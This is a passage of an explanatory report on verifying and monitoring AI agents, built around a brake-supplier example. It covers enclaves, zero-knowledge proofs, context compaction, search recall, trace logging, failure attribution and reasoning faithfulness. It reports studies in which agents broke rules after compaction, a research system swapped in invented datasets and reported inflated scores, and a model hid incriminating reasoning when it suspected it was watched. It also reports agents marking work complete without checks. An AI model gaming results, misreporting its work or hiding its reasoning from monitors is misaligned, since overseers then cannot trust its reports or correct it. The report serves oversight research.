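The pilot fell short of the full scheme. Gemini depended on proprietary code that the team could neither inspect nor restrict to approved functions, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild all the software to confirm its hashes. The guarantee depends on the cloud operator and chip maker not conspiring against a user, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the signature. The pilot made progress by showing that two organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Larger models will also need enclaves that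 span many machines, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

Even a perfect enclave proves only that certain software processed certain inputs. If the brake supplier tested a hosted model this way, it would also need proof that the provider serves the same model to ordinary customers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. To apply one to a model with secret weights *w*, the provider first publishes a commitment *c*, a short code that ties it to those weights. The customer sends an input *x* and receives an output *y*. The provider then proves that it knows weights for which

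commit(*w*) = *c* and *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*,

where *f* is the model's calculation. The customer can check the proof without learning *w*. If the provider secretly switched to a cheaper model, it could not produce a valid proof for the old commitment.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that the proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights.

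Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) gives the proving time per parameter per token as 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, on a model with 13 billion parameters, and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, a newer zero-knowledge system that ran on better hardware. At FlashProve's rate, proving a run of 500,000 tokens on a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token would take about two and a half hours. An agent's run would need at least that long, because the rate comes from inputs of 1,024 tokens and longer inputs take longer per token. A company could wait that long for an occasional audit, but hardly for every hazard table.

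Researchers have also begun to prove facts about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but the challenge was only 512 tokens long. To rule out contamination, a provider would have to prove something about all of its training data, which is far larger.

These proofs keep the provider's weights secret but usually not the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two proposals for zero-knowledge audits assume that the model's owner sees the whole audit. Like an enclave, a proof does not show that the model's answer is correct.

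### Whether a contract would be enough

This machinery may seem unnecessary if the parties can sign an agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and promises not to store prompts have long kept outside test questions confidential. They also found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck in enclave evaluations, so the technology still requires negotiation.

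An agreement solves the problem when its signers own the secret and can rely on each other to keep it. If a carmaker permits the supplier to use a hosted model, the agent can read the missing crash reports the next day. Many companies should probably ask for permission before settling for a weaker local model.

But the supplier and the provider cannot waive other people's rights. The crash data may belong to a carmaker or concern identifiable people, and Brundage and colleagues list privacy law and export controls among the legal limits on sharing. The supplier also cannot easily check whether the provider has kept its promise. A test project may end up in the training data by accident, and compensation would not make it a fair test again. An enclave makes an accidental leak much harder, so the supplier depends less on the promise.

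The provider must also agree to the contract, and a small customer has little leverage over it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The brake supplier can apply the same rule when choosing a provider by giving no credit for safety claims that the provider won't let anyone check.

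## What limited context windows do to the agent and its checkers

Even if the carmakers let the brake agent read every document, its model could not process them all at once. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process in one call. The instructions, tool results, run history and answer all have to fit within it.

GPT-6 Astra's context window holds 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Claude Fable 5.1's window holds one million (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*). Some open models have smaller windows, such as Kimi K2.6 with 256,000 tokens (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026, *You don't need long context*). The same paper puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens. Suppose the brake supplier has 4,000 failure reports of 800 tokens each and 300 requirements documents of 10,000 tokens each. Together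 they contain 6.2 million tokens, nearly seven times what GPT-6 Astra accepts as input.

An agent's own history also takes up space. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, cite an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for Qwen3-Coder-Next on a coding benchmark. This model's window holds 262,000 tokens. The average probably counts the same text many times, because the scaffold sends the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds *d* tokens, *n* turns process

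*d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 154 turns and 8 million tokens, *d* is about 670 and the final history about 103,000 tokens, which would fit. Belcak and colleagues' measurements also suggest that most coding tasks stay well inside the window. On SWE-bench Verified, the longest input in a typical run was 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a few runs reached 170,000 or more. Work on a company's whole archive is much more likely to exceed the limit.

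A workshop report can fail to influence the hazard table for three reasons. First, the context window may have had no room for it. Second, the report may have been in the window, but the model used it poorly. Models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains everything they need, an effect called context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites measured drops of 14% to 85%. Third, the agent may never have retrieved the report, because none of its searches returned it. A larger window makes room for more reports, but the model may still overlook what is in them.

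### How compaction works

When the history gets too long, most agents replace it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does it:

1. The scaffold counts tokens and starts a compaction when the count passes a threshold somewhat below the size of the window.
2. It sends the model the whole history and asks for a summary.
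3. The summary takes the place of the history in the model's input.
4. The agent carries on. The next compaction summarises a history that already begins with a summary.

Before summarizing its history, Claude Code tries cheaper measures, such as shortening long tool results. Many agents also keep the full transcript on disk, but it is no longer in the model's context. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a fresh summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5, so agents cannot do this for every request. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

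Suppose an engineer starts a session by telling the brake agent that reports marked L belong to a court case and that it must not quote them. Forty steps later, the summary reads: "1,900 reports read, 14 rows drafted. Next: look for cases of long pedal travel." The summary is accurate and contains what the agent needs for its next step, but it omits the rule about the court case. At step 45, the agent finds a clear description of the fault in a report marked L and quotes it. A reviewer who sees only the finished table has no reason to object.

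### How often rules disappear

Shiyang Chen measured this effect in *Governance Decay* (2026). Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Chen tested nine rules on seven models, three times each, so each row of the table covers 189 runs.

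| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule given, full history visible | 0% |
| Rule given, history then compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule put back word for word | 0% |

After compaction, the violation rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose mainly for rules that only the company could have supplied, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, where they went from 0% to 50%. For general safety rules, such as not revealing a secret key, they rose by only 6 points, because models tend to refuse such requests anyway.

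The cause was the missing rule, not the length of the session. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in a long, uncompacted history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

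Chen deliberately asked for very short summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. When he varied the limit, the violation rate was 7% at 300 words and 28% at 15 words. But real sessions may go through several compactions, and the rate reached 78% after four.

Pinning, Chen's term for putting the rule back after every compaction, took about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of the actions it allowed. Pinning works for rules that somebody can identify and quote in advance. The engineer could easily pin the rule about the court case. But if one report mentions in passing that the workshop had fitted non-standard brake pads, nobody would think to pin that, even though it may matter just as much.

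An agent that works on small projects may never compact its history, so it may follow every rule in fifty of the supplier's tests and then break one in its first large project. The test projects have to be long enough to trigger compaction about as often as real ones do.

### What a summary of limited length can hold

A better summariser would lose less, but Tirmazi and colleagues prove that there is a limit. They compare compaction to a standard problem in communication theory. Alice knows some data and can send Bob only one message, before she knows which question he will receive about the data. The summariser is in Alice's position, and the model that later reads the summary is in Bob's. They show that the shortest summary from which a model can answer a given set of questions, with a given error rate, is exactly as long as Alice's shortest message. This result is useful because mathematicians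 have already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

For example, the brake agent notes which *N* parts, out of *U* in the catalogue, appear in the failure reports. Later somebody asks whether a particular part is among them. To get every such answer right, the summary must identify the whole set, which takes at least

log₂ C(*U*, *N*) ≥ *N* log₂(*U*/*N*)

bits. For 1,000 parts from a catalogue of a million, this is about 10,000 bits, or some 1,250 characters of plain text. That is not much, but the minimum grows with the number of parts, so a summary of fixed length must eventually fail however good the model is.

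Actual summaries can lead to far more errors than the minimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it, and then asked the model whether particular addresses had been on the list. They had told the service in its instructions that these questions were coming. In three trials the model answered 51% to 56% of them wrongly, no better than guessing. The best possible summary of that length, about 1,800 characters, would have led to about 26% wrong answers. With the full list in its window, the model got 2% wrong. A long list of arbitrary addresses is unusually hard to summarise, and the test covered one service, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other work.

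The theorem applies only when the agent has to answer from the summary alone. Belcak and colleagues point out that a scaffold can save every message and let the agent search them. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which with GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones for requirements and test results. This should prevent many losses, but the agent has to know there is something to look for. In the court-case example, nothing in the summary would prompt a search for a rule about quotations.

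### Checking a summary against the run

Once a summary has replaced the history, the agent's later steps depend on it, so they can look perfectly coherent even if it is wrong. Slipstream, the system that Zhuofu Chen and colleagues built, gets around this by delaying the switch:

1. While the model writes the summary, the agent continues to work from the full history.
2. A model judge compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime. It checks that the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan.
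3. If the summary passes, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps. If it fails, the system repairs the summary first.

In one of their cases, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary contained an instruction to remove them everywhere. An agent working from the full history would have left the second file alone, and the judge looks for that difference.

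With two small open models, Slipstream raised the success rate over ordinary compaction by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on a web research benchmark. It also cut the time per task by 11% to 40%, because the agent no longer waited for the summary. Writing the summary in parallel without the judge saved most of that time but didn't improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check.

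The check covers only the few steps the agent takes while the summary is being written, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding. In the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour first appeared within that period. The check misses an omission that matters only forty steps later. Slipstream would probably miss the lost court-case rule unless the agent came across a report marked L during those first few steps.

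Compaction does not usually ruin an agent's work. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks and limited the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Success rates changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points compared with keeping the full history. This is compatible with Chen's results for two reasons. The scaffold pinned the most important rules by restoring the original task and the standing instructions unchanged after every compaction. The benchmarks also score mainly the outcome, so they can miss broken rules.

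### The checker's window

The people and models that check a run face the same limit. A history of 103,000 tokens is about one and a half times as long as *The Great Gatsby*, and few reviewers will read that much for one hazard table. Reviewers can check excerpts instead, which works for errors that are visible in one place.

Some errors are not. Suppose the agent reads at step 4 that a workshop had fitted heavy-duty brake pads to its test cars. At step 52 it uses the stopping distances of those cars to rate a hazard for standard cars. Neither step looks wrong by itself. A reviewer who reads 6 of the 60 steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing any particular step, but the chance of seeing both of these is

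(6/60) × (5/59) ≈ 0.8%.

A model judge that reads the trace in ten separate pieces covers every step but never has these two in context together. It could carry a summary from one piece to the next, but the summary of the first piece may leave out the brake pads because nothing yet shows that they will matter.

A checker has an advantage over the agent because it can start from the finished table. For each row, it can search the trace for everything about the reports the row cites. For the row about standard cars, that search would probably find the heavy-duty pads. Like other reviews of a finished table, this one misses hazards that the agent left out of the table.

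### Why good search results do not show that nothing is missing

Since the supplier's documents don't fit in the window, the agent has to search them. A typical retrieval system splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "slow pressure build-up" may miss a mechanic's note that the pedal "felt like a sponge".

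Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieved. If the archive contains 50 reports on the hazard and the agent retrieves 20 of them and nothing else, precision is 100% but recall is 40%. A reviewer can work out precision by reading the 20 reports, but recall also depends on the 30 that the agent missed.

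Sampling the rest of the archive gives only a rough estimate of how many relevant reports the agent missed. If an engineer reads 299 of the other 3,980 reports at random and finds none that are relevant, nearly 40 of the unread ones could still be relevant, at 95% confidence, which is about twice as many as the agent found. To rule out four or more missed reports at the same confidence, the engineer would have to read about 2,100.

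Searching works very well in benchmarks. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and let the agent read parts of them with ordinary search commands. Across seven benchmarks, this was never more than 0.4 points worse than giving the model the full input, and sometimes 30 or 40 points better. Some of the largest gains probably came from inputs that were too long for the model's window. But a benchmark question specifies what to look for, and the benchmark's designers know the complete answer. In one of the seven, the agent has to find 32 marked numbers, whereas the supplier doesn't know how many hazards there are.

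A model could instead read every failure report in batches and mark the relevant ones. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so reading all 3.2 million tokens would cost about $32. This is clearly worth doing for an important hazard table, and it removes the dependence on search terms. The model may still misjudge a report, and it has only one batch in context at a time. A hazard might show up only when someone compares a report with a requirement, and there are 1.2 million possible pairs.

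### Whether larger windows will remove the problem

Context windows have grown quickly, and models now find individual facts in them very reliably. The software developer Simon Willison reports that on OpenAI's test with eight hidden passages, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. Context rot may soon be a minor concern for looking up facts stated in the text.

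Models do much worse when they have to combine many parts of the input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Some of its tasks require state tracking, or working out the result of a long series of changes. In one, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, and the model has to say where the balls on one table are after many swaps. In another, the model reads successive changes to a program and has to reproduce a few lines of the final code. State-tracking scores fell steadily as the input grew, while fact-finding scores hardly changed. At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the six state-tracking tasks.

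*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly reports that several leading models did well on long inputs, but that all of their scores fell sharply when the researchers made the questions harder.

These tests make models look weaker than agents would be in practice. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, though a short program could follow the cups without a mistake. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may also do better. But a program can follow the cups because every swap has the same form. It is hard to write one that detects when a remark about brake pads in one report changes what the measurements in another mean.

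A window of seven million tokens would hold all of the supplier's documents, so no report would be left out for lack of room or because a search missed it. At GPT-6 Astra's current rates for long inputs, a sixty-step run that reread everything at each step would cost somewhat over $800, much less than an engineer would charge to read the archive once. The supplier would still need evidence that the model connects facts millions of tokens apart, which a high score for finding single passages does not provide.

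## What can be seen of an agent's reasoning and actions

If a hazard is missing from the brake agent's table, the agent may never have found the relevant report, may have lost it during compaction, or may have read it and dismissed it. The table looks the same in each case, but the engineers would fix the first problem with better searches, the second with a pinned note and the third with a clearer instruction. To choose a fix, they have to work out what happened from whatever the run left behind.

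### What observability means

Observability is how far someone can work out what happened inside a system from what it records and outputs. The term comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán gave it an exact meaning around 1960: a system is observable if its outputs over a limited period are enough to calculate its internal state. Take a car that moves along a straight road at a constant speed *v*. Its position *p* changes by

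*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) + *v*.

A sensor that records position makes the car observable, because two readings also give the speed, *v* = *p*(1) − *p*(0). If the sensor records only speed, the car is not observable, because even a thousand readings won't show where it started.

Agents' logs have the same limitation. If the supplier keeps a snapshot of its archive, an engineer needs only a list of the agent's searches to rerun them and recover what they returned. Without the snapshot, even a very long list may not show what the agent read. If inference is deterministic, the engineer can also replay the model's steps from saved inputs.

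Logging means keeping records, whether or not they help anyone answer a question. Explainability concerns why a model produced an output, in terms a person can understand. Even a perfect log might show only that the agent opened a crash report at step 31 and wrote the rating S1 at step 32, without showing why it chose that rating. If the agent adds "S1, because the car was moving slowly", it has given an explanation, but the explanation is faithful only if the car's speed actually influenced the rating.

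### What a useful trace holds

The brake supplier's engineers would need at least the following:

| Entry in the trace | What it would tell them | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each step | Whether the crash report was in the context window when the agent rated the hazard | The log keeps only what the model wrote |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a search found nothing or timed out | The log records the request but not the outcome |
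| Versions of the model, prompts and tools | Whether this is the agent they tested | The provider doesn't disclose a change |
| Retrieved sources, as they were at the time | Which edition of the rating guideline the agent used | The log links to a file that somebody later revises |
| Approvals | Who accepted a rating, and what they had seen | The engineer approves it by email |

Agent logs often omit the agents' inputs. The logs in Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the causes of agents' failures, record what each agent wrote but not the instructions, messages or documents it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 cases.

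A log of an agent's actions needs to include their outcomes, because a requested action can fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. Of the 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would have listed all 40 as done.

Long runs are especially likely to lose part of their record. A monitoring tool that read at most 2 MiB of each session's log would have missed 48.1% of the data in this collection, all of it from the six longest logs.

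### Why companies don't simply record everything

Storage is cheap, but a complete log holds everything the agent handled, including secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. The developer had typed some of it into prompts, and the agent had put more of it into its own messages and commands. The brake supplier's traces would also contain its customers' crash data, so the carmakers' restrictions on the original documents would also apply to the log.

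Khan and K S's own system, Soei, keeps a record without the contents. It notes that the agent edited a certain file, whether the edit succeeded and when a check ran, but it leaves out the prompts, commands and text of the file. It also protects the record from later changes. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash,

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

so a change to one entry no longer matches the hashes after it. The record was a fifth of the size of the original logs and contained none of the secrets. The chain doesn't stop someone who controls the whole file from rewriting it and recomputing every hash, unless another party holds a copy of the latest one.

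A record without contents can show that the agent ran a test after its last edit, but not what was in the agent's context when it made a wrong choice. A company that wants both privacy and a full investigation probably needs two records, one without contents that many people can see and a complete one that only a few can open.

Sometimes a log exists, but the output is no longer linked to it. An employee may copy a paragraph into a report, and a year later nobody knows which run it came from. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose building a signal into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, so an auditor with a register of the keys can work out which agent wrote which passage. The method requires every agent to add the signal as it writes, and it can't recover the documents the agent read or the tool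 calls it made.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. (In a system with only one agent, the "agent" is a part of it, such as the part that plans or the part that edits code.) Many steps in a failed run may be clumsy without being to blame, so researchers look for the decisive error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *S* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the decisive step is

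*t*\* = min { *t* : *S*(the run with step *t* corrected and all later steps repeated) = 1 }.

The definition also describes a method of going back to a step, correcting it, letting the agent continue from there and checking whether it now succeeds.

Researchers differ on which step to blame for a failure. Suppose the brake agent copies a speed of 130 km/h as 30 at step 12, and at step 40 a checking agent that should compare the figures with the source misses the mistake. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 12 is decisive. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they would choose step 40, because the checker could still have saved the run until then. An engineer would want to know about both. Experts also disagree when they apply the same definition. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, the experts' agreement on the step was 0.64, on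 a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In the first results on Who&When, from 2025, models usually picked the wrong step. Chen and colleagues cite accuracies of 51% to 54% for identifying the agent at fault and 12.5% to 13.5% for the step, while Zhang and colleagues report that even strong reasoning models generally scored below 10%. The two accounts probably refer to different models or parts of the benchmark.

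By August 2026 the best result had risen to 55.2% for the step and 71.2% for the agent, on the 126 logs from teams of agents that software had put together automatically. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, got there by changing how a model reads the log:

1. One model groups the steps into actions and links two actions when the later one reused something faulty from the earlier one.
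2. A second pass checks the resulting map against the log and corrects it.
3. Another model starts at a likely culprit and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if the log confirms the connection.

Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, probably because it could already recover the structure from the raw log. Some of the early failures were therefore caused by the format of the logs rather than a lack of evidence in them.

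The method named a step within three of the right one in 84% of cases, but these runs averaged about ten model calls, so that seven-step window covers most of a run. On the benchmark's other logs, which come from a human-designed system and are about three times as long, Bakish and colleagues found the exact step in only 29.3% of cases.

### Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

Labelling real failures by hand is slow, so researchers also take successful runs and plant a fault at a known step. The program in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 such logs. It compares the words and fragments of words in each step and learns which kinds of step tend to be the faulty one. A version trained on failures that had arisen naturally found the faulty step in 27.1% of 218 failures of that kind.

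The high figure seems to depend partly on familiar patterns. When Duan and colleagues tested the program on planted faults in agent systems it had not been trained on, it found the right step in 49.0% of the logs. Always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%. A company considering a diagnostic tool because of its results on planted faults should therefore test it on the company's own real failures before buying it.

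Attribution can still save an engineer time if it supplies a shortlist of steps to check. On the short Who&When logs, the three steps the program ranked as most suspicious included the right one in 77.8% of cases, compared with 34.6% for three steps chosen at random.

All of these tests also start from a run that somebody knows has failed, so the supplier would first have to notice that its hazard table was wrong.

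### What happens when part of the trace is missing

To measure how much the record matters, Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Software between each system and its model saved everything they exchanged. The researchers then removed parts of these traces and asked a diagnosing agent to find the cause of each failure again. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' standing instructions and tools, and the system's design.

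| What the diagnosing agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither, only outputs | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative gain in finding the faulty step when the full trace is available instead of outputs alone, an increase of 13 percentage points. Inputs mattered most for finding the step because outputs don't show where a mistake began. If an agent gives a wrong speed, its output doesn't show whether it misread a correct document or repeated another agent's mistake.

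The diagnosing agent also did better when it could rerun the system from a suspicious step, getting 33% of steps right. It did worse without the correct answer to the original task, getting 26% right. The supplier would usually not have that answer.

Even with a complete record, about 70% of the decisive steps went unidentified. Early mistakes were the hardest to trace. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs a fixed team, the diagnosing agent found 8% of the early errors, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the late ones. By the time an early mistake causes visible trouble, it can look like another agent's error. The study used models from 2025 and earlier. Newer ones would probably do better with the same traces, but they would still have to guess at any inputs that weren't saved.

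### What a finished report leaves out

A failed run is at least obvious, but a polished report may hide that anything went wrong. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) found this problem in two systems that do machine learning research and write it up without human help.

An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), describes a test in which the researchers gave the systems data with 20% or 30% of the test labels secretly reversed. Since nobody can predict which labels are wrong, a valid method should score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. In 4 of 20 runs, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97% and 100%. The code showed that it had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or invented one, not that it had looked at the answers. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the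 replacement.

Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their test results. The researchers offered The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. The system chose that project in 49% of trials. When the test scores agreed with the training results, it never chose the worst project. A reader of the system's paper sees only the chosen project, much as readers in Miao and colleagues' experiment saw one analysis out of a hundred.

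Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could detect such flaws. Half the projects it examined contained a given flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also saw the logs, intermediate results and code.

This is strong evidence that the manuscripts did not contain what an auditor needed, at least for flaws of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how an audit would go in practice, because the researchers planted some of the flaws and told the auditor which kind to look for. Real projects are also unlikely to be flawed half the time. In the 2025 version, where the auditor did somewhat worse, it caught 78% of the flawed projects using the full records but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag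 78 of those and 270 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

Even without an automatic auditor, the brake supplier can ask for the trace and the scripts along with the table. An engineer can then check whether the agent rated hazards from all the failure reports or from a convenient sample.

### Why written reasoning may leave out the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text, so it may be an incomplete record of why the agent acted as it did, even though it seems to state the reasons. A model's calculations take place in its internal numbers, and only some of what influences them has to appear in words. If training rewards correct answers, listing every influence on them earns no extra reward.

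Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that should not matter. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The measure is

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

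In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rest of the reasoning could look sensible.

The supplier could run the same test by having an engineer give the agent a workshop report twice, the second time with an added remark that the customer hopes to avoid S3 ratings. If the rating falls from S3 to S1 and the agent's reasoning mentions only the car's speed, the reasoning omits the remark that changed the rating.

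However, a model can follow a simple hint without writing about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that models could exploit only through lengthy reasoning, and that reasoning nearly always revealed what they had done. This is a good argument for monitoring reasoning to catch difficult misconduct, because a reader has a chance to see a harmful plan if the model needs written steps to make it.

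Written reasoning reveals less about a model as the model learns to do more without writing anything down. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without writing out any steps, an order of magnitude beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could also control what it wrote in its reasoning. When researchers told several models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, only GPT-6 Astra managed it. It could keep incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and seemed more likely to do so when it suspected it was being watched. OpenAI itself says that this control makes the reasoning less trustworthy for detecting misalignment.

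A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model up to that point, and says it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI also reports that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Fewer flags indicate better behaviour if the monitors detect misbehaviour equally well in both models. But if the monitors rely on reasoning that the newer model controls better, they may have missed some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the drop. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

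### Summaries of reasoning

Customers of hosted models often can't read the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the full text. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage, since a rival could use the full text to train its own model. OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the text, which works best if the developer doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable. Outside testers have sometimes seen the hidden text, but only under restrictions.

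Summarizing an agent's reasoning can also lose information. Suppose the brake agent's full reasoning includes the sentence "I can't open the guideline, so I'll assume last year's definitions still apply." A summary might read "Applied the severity definitions to each hazard." Both are true, but only the first would lead an engineer to check the guideline. The supplier can't tell from the summary whether the full reasoning included such a sentence, but it can look in the trace for a failed attempt to open the file.

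### Why reasoning is still worth reading

Unfaithful reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence than of a problem. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the customer's wish influenced a rating. Assume that the reasoning would mention the wish in 25% of cases in which it mattered, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the hints, and in 1% of cases in which it did not. If the reasoning mentions it, the chance becomes

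0.20 × 0.25 / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 86%.

If the reasoning contains no worrying passage, the chance falls only from 20% to about 16%. An engineer should therefore act on a worrying passage but not be much reassured by the absence of one. If a model learned to keep such passages out of its reasoning, the 25% would be too high and the calculation would change.

An agent's stated reasoning is useful even when it doesn't fully explain what caused the output. It may name the report the agent relied on, an assumption it made or an alternative it rejected, and an engineer can check each of these against the documents. If the agent writes that it chose a severity rating of S1 because the car was travelling at 20 km/h, but the speed in the report is 120 km/h, the rating needs correcting whether or not the speed was the model's real reason.

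### What agents say they have done

Agents usually finish with a report on their own work, and busy people may read nothing else. Khan and K S measured how often evidence backed up such reports. They divided their 45 sessions into episodes, each running from one developer message to the next. In the 893 episodes where the agent had edited code, a program looked for any check after the last edit, such as running the changed script, opening the page in a browser or running a test.

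It found no check in 224 episodes, or 25.1%. To see how reliable the program was, Khan read samples of 30 episodes. The program was right about 83.3% of the episodes it had labelled unchecked and 96.7% of those it had labelled checked. The corrected share of unchecked episodes is therefore

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent had also kept to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked as completed after editing something, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

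The measured share of unchecked episodes depends heavily on what counts as a check. The program's first version gave a figure of 42.1% because it did not count informal checks, such as loading the changed code to see whether it produced an error. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all the checks the agent ran.

These figures come from one developer, who is also the study's first author and judged the samples himself. Other people's agents may behave quite differently. An unchecked edit may still be correct, and the agent may reasonably have left the testing to the developer. But the study does show that this agent often marked items "completed" after making an edit, without having seen the edit work.

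An agent's closing message may also leave out something that went wrong. If the brake agent could not open one folder and did not mention it, the hazard table might be missing a year of workshop reports. Ordinary software can catch this kind of omission. A script can list every tool call that failed or returned nothing and put the list beside the closing message. It can also compare the reports the agent opened with those in the archive. If the agent writes "all reports reviewed" after opening 3,700 of 4,000, the engineer will know which 300 to ask about. The script can't tell whether the agent took proper account of the other 3,700, because a trace shows that a report entered the model's input but not how the model used it.

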